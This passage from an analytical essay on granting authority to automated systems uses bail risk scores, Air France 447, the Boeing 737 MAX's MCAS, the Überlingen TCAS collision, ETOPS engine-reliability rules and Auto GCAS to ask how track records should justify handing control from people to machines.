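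Recommendations can also influence judges beyond the information they contain. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Perhaps judges expect less blame for releasing someone if the official advice was to release them. Still, *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

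### Meehl's broken leg

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument for letting people override a formula. In his example, an equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the equation, because it has no variable for broken legs. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) also cites Meehl's work among the research showing that statistical models generally predict better than people do.

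*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that a judge may need to override a risk score when the data contain errors or the case has unusual features. For example, a defendant who is now in a coma will not flee, even if the score is high.

The argument is sound, but it justifies few overrides. Suppose two cases in every hundred contain a real broken leg, and a judge overrides the score in eighteen. Even if she spots both, sixteen of her overrides rest on something else. If each of those does one unit of harm on average, the two good ones must each do more than eight units of good for her overrides to help overall. Some of the sixteen may reflect a different view of how many people to release, but the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse even after Angelova and colleagues allowed for that. Most of those judges could not tell a broken leg from a detail like a missing telephone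 number.

The better judges' results show that judges can have useful information the model lacks. Much of it seems to have been ordinary, though, such as a defendant's addiction or lack of money, and a court could record such facts and add them to the model. That would leave judges with the rare cases. A court could ask them to write down the decisive fact before overriding, then check how those cases turned out. This check works only for overrides in favour of release, because the court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

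### Aims other than preventing misconduct

Judges may have good reasons other than risk for overrides that look like bad predictions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes work by Stevenson and Doleac on sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores and used the scores less over time. Someone who thinks young people are less blameworthy won't see this leniency as an error. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on the same work to argue that choosing which outcome to predict is a value judgement.

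Angelova and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that judges may have aims besides preventing misconduct. In the city they study, the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues other aims exceeds her authority, even if her motives are kind. The reply doesn't apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately weigh several aims.

Even for bail, risk alone doesn't determine the right decision. Imai and colleagues point out that defendants who are equally likely to reoffend if released can respond differently to bail. It might deter one, make no difference to another, and make a third more likely to reoffend, perhaps because he loses his job. A score that predicts only what happens after release would be the same for all three.

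### Arrests as a measure of crime

Risk scores are trained on arrest records, which depend on policing as well as behaviour. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 released defendants, of whom 200 commit a crime, but the police arrest half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The records will show 100 offenders in the first and 50 in the second, so a score trained on them will rate people from the first as twice as risky. Tests that compare the score's predictions with later arrests won't reveal the error.

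A common defence of pretrial risk scores is that they aren't racially biased. Advancing Pretrial, which promotes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), cites research from Fulton County that found no evidence that the tool gave people of colour higher scores than their outcomes warranted. If those outcomes include arrests, the test can't detect bias in the arrests themselves, which weakens the defence.

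Judges see the same arrest records as the algorithm and can add biases of their own. In the mid-Atlantic city, only about a third of judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. That comparison relies partly on arrests, but the judges did about as badly when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend less on where the police patrol. In Wisconsin, however, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail especially often for non-white defendants, so replacing judges with a score won't reliably make decisions fairer.

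### What a defendant is owed

Some people would object to automatic detention even if the algorithm were more accurate and perfectly fair. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* describes the view that human decisions are morally superior and more legitimate because they treat each person as an individual. It also explains that "black box" algorithms are troubling because judges can't understand or review them. On this view, a defendant is entitled to have a person hear his case, give reasons and answer for the result.

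Supporters of scores can reply that a simple points system is easier to inspect than a judge's thinking, and that many defendants don't get a reasoned judgement now. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judge has usually decided before the defendant appears on screen, the prosecutor is almost never there, and the judge typically asks no questions.

These are strong criticisms of the hearings, but they don't show that a machine should be allowed to jail people. Even if an algorithm's track record shows that it makes fewer mistakes, a defendant who thinks it is wrong about him would have no one to argue with. A court could therefore let the algorithm release low-risk defendants automatically, since few of them would complain, but still require a judge to hear the case and give reasons before detaining anyone, however accurate the algorithm's predictions had been.

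### Rules that require a human

Many governments try to make algorithms safe by requiring human oversight. Ben Green argues against relying on this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He finds that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably correct an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. He argues that requiring oversight creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a flawed system and reduces the accountability of the vendors and officials behind it.

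The mid-Atlantic results mostly support Green. Judges there had full power to override the algorithm, plenty of practice, and facts that the algorithm lacked, yet most of them made the results worse. Wisconsin is a partial exception, since judges who rejected harsh recommendations spared some people needless bail. Green's criticism is therefore a reason for a court to measure whether its judges catch errors before counting their presence as a safeguard, not a reason to remove them. It also means that the court should hold the vendor responsible for the algorithm's mistakes whether or not its judges catch errors.

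Making the recommendations binding would also make them harder to evaluate. Researchers could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved only because some judges released people whom others would have jailed. If every judge had to follow the same cutoff, nobody above it would be released, and the court could no longer learn whether the cutoff was right. To keep learning, it would have to keep releasing some defendants whom the algorithm recommends detaining.

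## Control passing between pilots and autopilots

Unlike judges, who choose when to override a risk score, pilots often have to take control at whatever moment the autopilot disconnects.

### What an autopilot controls

On an airliner, the pilots choose a route, altitude and heading, and the autopilot moves the plane's control surfaces to follow them. A second system, the autothrust, adjusts the engines to hold a chosen speed. The pilots can switch off both systems at any time. The autopilot also disconnects automatically if it loses the measurements it needs. An alarm then sounds, and control passes to the "pilot flying", the crew member responsible for the controls at that moment, whether or not that pilot knows what has gone wrong.

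On a modern Airbus, flight-control computers still operate when the autopilot is off. They turn the pilot's movements of a small stick into movements of the control surfaces, following rules called control laws. Under "normal law", they prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. If the computers lose reliable speed readings, they change to "alternate law", which removes this protection and leaves only a warning. A single fault can therefore give the pilot the controls and remove the stall protection at the same time.

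### Air France 447

This happened on 1 June 2009 to an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight using data from its recorders.

The A330 measures its speed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. Ice crystals probably blocked them as the plane crossed a band of storms at 35,000 feet. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two. The captain had left for a rest break about eight minutes before the blockage, and the less experienced of his two copilots was flying.

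| Time (UTC) | Events |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. Alternate law replaces normal law. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds". The plane is starting to climb steeply. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The plane has lost about 50 knots. |
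| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. The plane peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The plane is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The plane hits the sea, still stalled. |

The long stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. BEA simulated the start of that period without the copilot's inputs and found that the plane would have slowly rolled to one side and changed little in altitude. The copilot needed to make small corrections to keep the wings level and otherwise hold the nose and engines steady, which is roughly what the official procedure for unreliable speed readings required. Neither copilot called for that procedure.

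The cockpit displays and warnings made the problem harder to recognise. The computers had detected that the speed readings were wrong, but the crew saw only messages about the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and came back, at times pointing nose-up. The stall warning was also designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air are unreliable at low speeds. Deep in the stall, the warning therefore restarted when the pilots lowered the nose and could stop when they raised it.

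### Thirteen flights that ended safely

BEA examined 13 earlier cases of the same fault, in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every crew kept the plane within its safe limits, but there was no sign that any of them had used the procedure. Many crews in such incidents also thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what was happening, so the reaction on Flight 447 wasn't unique to its two pilots.

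According to the BEA, Air France, Airbus and the regulators thought the risk was under control because a procedure existed and no known event had taken a plane far off its path. They concentrated on better probes, which Air France first fitted to a plane two days before the crash.

By the standard behind the rule of three, 13 safe outcomes are very weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible with a disaster in up to 21% of such events. The same 13 flights were much stronger evidence of a problem with the safeguard, which had apparently failed every time. An airline that had counted how often crews used the procedure, as well as how often they landed safely, would have found the problem before an accident.

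Even the outcomes were less reassuring than they looked. BEA left a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM out of the 13 because it had no crew report. On that flight both pilots pulled the nose up, one as far as the stick would go, and the stall warning sounded several times. They then pushed the nose down so hard that anything loose would have floated off the floor. The plane stayed within 600 feet of its altitude, so the flight would have looked like one of the calmer events in a record of altitude changes.

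In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the AF447 crash. Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" which the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with probe icing and inadequate training. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus Air France guilty* (2026). If the ruling stands, a company that designs or operates a system can't escape responsibility for a failure by having a person in control when it happens.

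### Why the hardest cases go to people out of practice

An autopilot's record covers only the flying it does before it disconnects. Millions of smooth hours in cruise can't be used to predict how a flight will go once the speed readings fail, because by then the autopilot is off. If the plane crashes, the error may be recorded as the pilot's. Comparing an autopilot's record with a pilot's is therefore misleading, because pilots have to handle the difficult situations that autopilots hand over.

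The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why those cases are so hard for the person who gets them. Physical skills and the ability to recall how a process works both fade without use. But people usually have to take over because something is wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also pointed out that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned before automation arrived, which later generations would never have had.

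The pilot flying Air France 447 had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but had made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes each time, he did less than three hours of manual flying, under 1% of the total. Neither copilot had practised manual flying at high altitude, so they had never had a chance to learn some of the skills they appeared to have lost.

The chance of an accident of this kind on any one flight is

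chance of a handoff × chance that the crew fails to cope with it

Suppose an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly on 10 flights in 100,000 and crews mishandle 1% of those events, causing one accident per million flights. A better autopilot disconnects on only 5 flights in 100,000, but crews have less practice and mishandle 3%. The accident rate rises to 1.5 per million, even though the autopilot's record has improved. This doesn't have to happen, and flying has become extremely safe with autopilots in use. But halving the number of disconnections reduces accidents only if the share that crews mishandle less than doubles.

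Evidence on manual skill suggests that thinking suffers more than handling. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an extra hour of hand-flying won't be enough if pilots stop following what the plane is doing the rest of the time. (The decline in polyp detection among Polish endoscopists may be a medical example of skill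 loss.)

### How long it takes to take over

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. In a driving simulator, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people travelling at 70 miles an hour to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A design based on the average driver would leave the slowest without enough time.

A quick takeover can also be a bad one. The copilot on Air France 447 did well by this measure because he took the controls almost at once, but he apparently never understood what was happening. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The captain of Flight 447 returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the plane was already falling and his two colleagues couldn't explain why.

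Bainbridge advised that a process should shut itself down if it can stop safely. A plane in the air can't, so somebody has to stabilise it, and that person needs regular practice. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator if that was impossible. Since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

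A prescription system is easier to stop than an aircraft. If the software can't read a patient's file, it can leave the renewal for a doctor to review that afternoon. That makes it safer to give the system authority, provided the clinic still has enough doctors to handle the queue when the software fails for all patients at once.

### How MCAS gained authority

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to deal with automation that kept acting when it should have stopped. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise when it was already pointing steeply upwards. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off, so it shared control with a pilot flying by hand.

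Boeing designed MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic stabiliser system, for an extreme high-speed turn that airline pilots almost never make. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. After the accidents, Boeing reduced the system's authority.

| Version | When it acted | How far it could lower the nose |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | High speed, when both the angle to the airflow and the g-force were high | 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement |
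| As approved in 2017 | Also at low speed, on the reading of one angle sensor | Up to 2.5 degrees, and again if the high reading continued |
| After the 2020 changes | Only if two angle sensors agreed | Once per event, and never more than the pilot could counter by pulling back |

The stabiliser could travel a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full activations could take it close to its limit.

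The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the US and nine other aviation authorities, describes MCAS changing "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The reviewers found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety assessments to reflect this change, and hadn't evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted.

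Some staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, also didn't know about the change. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found Boeing didn't submit certification documents about the increase in power. According to Courthouse News, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the increase, but the engineers certifying the plane and the people approving pilot training told the inspector general that they didn't. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft crew manual, so most pilots had no way to know that they might have to override it.

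Boeing assumed that a pilot who felt the nose being forced down would correct it immediately. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the sensor failure that might cause the movement and would also set off several other alarms. Boeing also had evidence against this assumption. In 2020 the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

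### Two crashes and a smaller permission

On 28 October 2018, a faulty angle sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. Their report to the maintenance staff left out the most important details. The next morning, another crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly brought it back up. Shortly after he passed control to the copilot, the plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

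As evidence, the safe landing had the same weakness as the 13 Airbus flights. It showed that a crew with an extra pilot could cope, but the airline treated the plane as fit to fly.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX cut the electric power, as instructed. But the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the power back on, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. The instructions were again based on the assumption that a crew could recover from the failure once told which steps to take.

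US authorities grounded the plane three days later and lifted the ban in November 2020. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The revised software compares both sensors and turns MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Pilots also had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX again. These changes limited the system's authority enough that the crew could overcome it, so safety no longer depended on the crew diagnosing the fault within seconds.

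MCAS shows why evidence gathered at one level of authority doesn't cover a higher one. A test in which a pilot easily corrects a 0.6-degree movement is little evidence that pilots can handle a 2.5-degree movement that repeats. Similarly, 3,000 renewals without errors at an unchanged dose would be poor evidence for letting a prescription system change doses. The software might be just as accurate, but an error could do much more harm and the doctor might have less chance to undo it. Any increase in authority should restart the safety analysis, even if the software hasn't changed.

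The approval process also had an impressive record, and the joint review credits it with helping to reduce fatal airliner crashes to about one in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. The FAA had left a large share of the approvals on the MAX to Boeing's staff, a common practice that the reviewers didn't consider unsafe if the regulator supervises it properly. But the process had earned its record largely on aircraft with simpler systems, and the reviewers questioned whether showing that each part complied with the rules was still enough when the parts affected one another.

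### When a controller and a machine disagree

In both the Airbus and Boeing accidents, the crews needed to know more about what the automation was doing. At Überlingen in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002, a crew understood the machine's instruction, but a human controller was telling them to do the opposite.

A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft by radio. When two planes get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate so one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

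The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS issued a command to climb, and the cargo plane's TCAS issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The planes collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, killing all 71 people on both planes.

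The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for choosing between the controller and TCAS, and Germany's accident investigators found that the international guidance on TCAS was incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one captain followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of his TCAS instruction to climb.

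In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the plane. Once a crew reports that it is responding to TCAS, the controller must stop trying to change the plane's path until the conflict is over. Controllers manage traffic the rest of the time, so TCAS has priority only for a narrow decision that lasts a few seconds.

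This priority doesn't depend on TCAS having better judgement than controllers in general. It depends on the two units coordinating their commands, which works only if both crews obey. Suppose each crew independently follows TCAS with probability c, and otherwise follows a controller who is giving the opposite instruction. The chance that exactly one of them follows TCAS, which sends both planes the same way, is

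2c(1 − c)

If nobody follows TCAS, this chance is zero. It rises to 50% when half of crews follow it, then falls to 18% at 90% and about 2% at 99%. The actual risk is far smaller because real controllers usually don't contradict TCAS, but the pattern still complicates the idea of earning authority gradually. If each airline had told its pilots to obey TCAS only once it was satisfied with the system's record, there would have been a period when mixed responses were most likely. Regulators could still build up evidence from simulations and recorded near misses, but the rule about whom to obey had to change for everyone at once.

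## Flight permissions that depend on failure rates

The TCAS rule changed for every crew at once, but regulators have relaxed the limits on twin-engine airliners in steps. For four decades, they have let these planes fly further from the nearest airport as engines proved more reliable. Under the rules, known as ETOPS (now short for "extended operations"), regulators approve aircraft and airlines, not automated judgement, and an engine that stops is much easier to notice than a bad decision. But ETOPS is a rare case of permission expanding with a track record over a long period. Regulators set out in advance which failures to count, how many to tolerate at each step and when to withdraw permission.

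### From 60 minutes to 330

By default, a US airline must keep a twin-engine plane within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, flying on one engine in still air. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) explains that this limit reflected the reliability of engines when the rule was written. The agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes more generally in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it added 207 minutes for the North Pacific, but only when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. AIN's *Boeing To Offer up to 330-Minute ETOPS on 777* (2011) reports that the FAA later approved some Boeing 777s to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport.

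The aircraft and the airline need separate approvals. For the aircraft, the main measure is how often engines shut down in flight across all planes worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. An engine-hour is one engine running for an hour, so a twin-engine plane adds 20 on a ten-hour flight. The shutdown rates below come from the FAA's *Appendix K*, and the last column gives the experience that the 1988 guidance normally required of an airline.

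| Longest diversion | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 0.05 | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 0.05, with fixes that should bring it to 0.02 | A year with that aircraft and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | A year at 120 minutes |
| 207 minutes, North Pacific only | 0.02 | Existing 180-minute approval |
| Other limits beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | Not covered in 1988 |

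The worldwide fleet must normally build up 250,000 engine-hours first. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, that means five shutdowns. By the 95% standard behind the rule of three, that count is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.042, twice the limit for 180 minutes, so it is weak evidence on its own that the engine meets the limit. Manufacturers also have to find the cause of each shutdown where they can and, unless the rate is already low enough, show that they have a fix.

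### What the rate means on a long flight

Regulators most want to prevent the loss of both engines, which is too rare to count directly. They would need 150 million flights without a case to show that it happens on fewer than one flight in 50 million. Instead, they count shutdowns of single engines and use a model to estimate how often two would happen together.

A rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours is one shutdown every 50,000 engine-hours. On a ten-hour flight, the chance that one of the two engines shuts down is therefore 20 in 50,000, or 1 in 2,500. If the plane is then three hours from an airport, the chance that the other engine fails on the way is 3 in 50,000, or about 1 in 17,000. Multiplying the two gives one double failure in about 42 million flights. For a flight of T hours, a diversion of D hours and a shutdown rate of E per engine-hour, the chance is approximately

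2T · E × D · E = 2TDE²

For ten-hour flights, this gives:

| Diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Flights per double failure |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 million |
| 120 minutes | 0.02 | 63 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 42 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 91 million |

The figures overstate the risk from unrelated failures, because a plane is at its maximum distance from an airport for only part of the flight. They also show why the FAA demands fixes at the 120-minute step. An engine that barely met the limit of 0.05 would be riskier at 120 minutes than a better engine at 330 minutes.

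The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that led to the 2007 rule, uses a similar model. It calculates risk by multiplying the length of the route by the average diversion distance and the square of the shutdown rate, so halving the shutdown rate allows four times the distance for the same risk. The FAA concluded that, at a shutdown rate of 0.01, unrelated engine failures no longer needed to limit how far a plane could go. Other equipment, such as the cargo hold's fire suppression system, would set the limit.

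European regulators preferred a shutdown-rate limit that fell from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one. This was reasonable because, at a fixed shutdown rate, a ten-hour diversion carries more than three times the risk of a three-hour one. But the FAA's simpler rule is probably almost as safe, because unrelated failures are not the main danger.

### When two engines fail for the same reason

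Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that soon stops the other engine too. At a shutdown rate of 0.02, these shared causes would produce a double failure on one ten-hour flight in 2.5 million, about 17 times as often as unrelated failures during a three-hour diversion. Halving the shutdown rate would cut unrelated double failures by three quarters but those with a shared cause only by half. Shared causes therefore make up more of the remaining risk as engines improve.

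In its 2003 proposal, the FAA called shared causes, chains of failures and running out of fuel the biggest threats to long flights. An Eastern Airlines jet nearly lost all three engines after mechanics installed the same part wrongly on each. Volcanic ash over Alaska severely damaged all four engines of a Boeing 747. Two twin-engine airliners, one in Canada and one in the Azores, ran out of fuel and had to land without engine power. The shutdown rate would give little warning of such events, so ETOPS also has rules aimed at particular causes. For example, the same person should not service both engines before a flight.

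A hospital that used one AI system to check another's prescriptions would face the same problem, because two systems built on the same model may well miss the same errors. If each missed one error in 100, together they could miss more than the one in 10,000 expected if their misses were independent.

### Counting failures fairly

An airline can exceed the limit through bad luck. The FAA's 2007 rule compares two airlines whose twin-engine planes fly ten hours a day. An airline with 100 planes logs 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline with ten planes logs 73,000, so one shutdown puts it at 0.014. Because the rate covers the previous 12 months, that airline stays above the limit for a year. If its true rate were exactly 0.01, it would have at least one shutdown in about half of all years.

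The FAA therefore won't revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate. Airlines must report shutdowns to the FAA within 96 hours and investigate them. The agency can shorten the permitted diversion time or withdraw the approval if it finds a common cause or a systemic problem in how the airline runs its ETOPS flights. A small clinic would need similar treatment, since one bad renewal in a few hundred is weak evidence that the system is worse there than elsewhere.

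The definition of a shutdown also affects the rate. Briefly switching an engine off and on again counts, even if the engine then runs normally, but an automatic relight by the engine's computer doesn't. Losing useful thrust doesn't count either if nobody shuts the engine down, although the remaining engine has to do the same work as after a shutdown. Appendix K partly makes up for this by requiring manufacturers to list and investigate such events when they apply for approval based on service experience.

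### The Boeing 777's approval without a service record

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to fly the 777 on 180-minute routes from its first day in service. The plane would have no service record by then, so the FAA had to decide what could replace one. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set out five requirements:

- Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns, not only to keep the plane safe after one.
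- It had to show how the design avoided faults that had caused shutdowns or diversions on earlier planes.
- One engine of each type had to complete the equivalent of 3,000 flights on the ground, and a plane with each type had to make 1,000 flights that imitated airline service.
- Failures during flight testing had to be similar in type and frequency to those on planes that already had 180-minute approval.
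- Boeing had to track and fix problems during testing and for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours in service.

Two organisations that commented on the plan objected to 180-minute approval without service experience. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving to 180 after 20,000 engine-hours for an engine derived from an earlier design, or 50,000 for one with new technology. The FAA replied that 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS planes had appeared within 3,000 flights.

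The FAA also agreed with another critic that the tests couldn't measure the shutdown rate with any confidence. If the 1,000 test flights had averaged three hours, they would have totaled 6,000 engine-hours. Having no shutdowns in that time would have shown only that the rate was below 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is 25 times the limit. Showing that the rate was below the limit of 0.02 would take 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown.

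The agency's best argument was that random failures had not been a major cause of unreliable engines. Most problems came from mistakes in design or manufacturing that enough testing could have found. A test that exposes such a mistake can be more useful than thousands of uneventful hours, because engineers can then remove the mistake from every engine. But the test must reproduce the conditions that cause the failure, and someone must recognise what it revealed.

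The FAA approved the first 777, with Pratt & Whitney engines, on 30 May 1995, a week before it entered service. FlightGlobal reported that European authorities were set to allow only 120 minutes. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), all three engine types for the 777 went at least a year without a shutdown. Their shutdown rates later peaked at 0.016, 0.018 and, for one month, 0.021.

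Those rates are good, but the tests had missed significant design problems in every engine type. Inspectors who took the test engines apart had seen early signs of some of these problems but recorded them as minor deviations from normal. The same conditions later caused shutdowns and diversions. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early faults. Maintenance also caused problems. During a fleet upgrade, someone left a plastic shipping cap in an oil line, which led to a shutdown, and the problem happened again six weeks later.

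The flights were also a poor match for the permission Boeing wanted. Only 91 of the 1,000 lasted two hours or more. The FAA had chosen short flights because most shutdowns happen during take-off and climb, but problems such as ice from trapped water may form only after hours in the cold. The Federal Register (2003) published the new rules that October. They required full inspections after the engine tests and replaced the 1,000 flights with tests focused on long flights and diversions.

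### When a clean record came too early

The next generation of the Boeing 737 showed that good test results can be misleading. Boeing put it through much of the 777 test programme, but not the 1,000 flights, and found no significant design problems in the engines. The FAA therefore agreed to consider 120-minute approval after only 15,000 engine-hours in service. The fleet reached that total in April 1998 without an engine shutdown.

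The first shutdown came on 9 May, while the FAA was still assessing the plane, and five more followed by the end of July. The rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.05. By the rule of three, the earlier 15,000 hours without a shutdown were only enough to establish that the rate was below 0.2, so that record was never enough to justify the permission by itself. The FAA approved the plane about a year after it entered service, when it had over 300,000 engine-hours and a rate of 0.020.

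Engineers had started fixing faults as they appeared, but so many planes were entering service that new problems arrived faster than fixes. Software can spread much faster than airliners. A company that supplied a renewal system to 1,000 clinics in a week could quickly build a large record, but an undiscovered fault would also reach many patients before anyone could correct it.

The FAA argued that even if it had approved the 737 early, its reporting system would have revealed the problems in time to order changes or withdraw approval. That may be right, and Appendix K still lets manufacturers seek approval by combining 15,000 engine-hours with much of the testing required of a new plane. But the safety of this route depends heavily on how quickly someone finds and fixes the remaining faults.

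### Cutting the permission for the Boeing 787

In April 2018, the FAA cut the maximum diversion time for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140. Several engines had failed over the previous year. Rolls-Royce had found that some compressor blades could vibrate and crack when an engine ran at high thrust under particular conditions.

This was especially dangerous on a long diversion. After one engine fails, the pilots normally increase thrust on the other and may keep it high for hours. The first failure could therefore lead to a second, since the remaining engine might already have cracked blades. The standard calculation, which gives both engines the same constant failure rate, would have badly underestimated the risk.

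If the remaining engine were 100 times as likely as usual to fail in each hour, the chance of losing both engines on a ten-hour flight with a 330-minute diversion would rise from one in 91 million to about one in 900,000. This assumes a normal shutdown rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours. Cutting the diversion to 140 minutes would reduce the risk by 58%, or by more if the cracks grew as the engine ran.

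The FAA acted on the cause of the failures, without waiting for more shutdowns to push the average over a threshold. It also kept the restriction narrow, so airlines could still fly the affected planes on routes closer to airports, and 787s with General Electric engines kept their longer limits. Rolls-Royce designed a replacement blade. If a prescription system were found to have a fault in its doses for patients with kidney disease, the equivalent would be to send all those patients back to a doctor while ordinary renewals continued.

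### A system that takes control from the pilot

Reliable engines give pilots more freedom to choose a route. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) instead takes control away from pilots, and is meant for those who have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or failed to notice the ground. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16 fighters in 2014.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the plane would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the plane will soon be too close to the ground to pull up safely, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. An unconscious pilot can't approve a recommendation, so a version that only gave advice would fail in some of the cases where it was needed most.

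Its designers had three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid hitting the ground. Preventing a crash came last because fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose. If one flight in 100,000 would end in a collision with the ground, and the system took over needlessly on one flight in 1,000, there would be at least 100 needless takeovers for each crash it prevented. Pilots might then switch it off, and a sudden climb in combat could be fatal.

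The designers dealt with this by making the system wait until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. This leaves little room for error in the map or the predicted path. But it also means that the system's authority covers only a few seconds in which the pilot is very unlikely to be in control of the situation. (The autopilot on Air France 447 did the reverse and handed control back when the crew was least prepared.)

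Test pilots dived at the ground to check that the system would intervene in time, and flew aggressively at low level to check that it would not intervene unnecessarily. Testing only the dives would have favoured a system that intervened too often.

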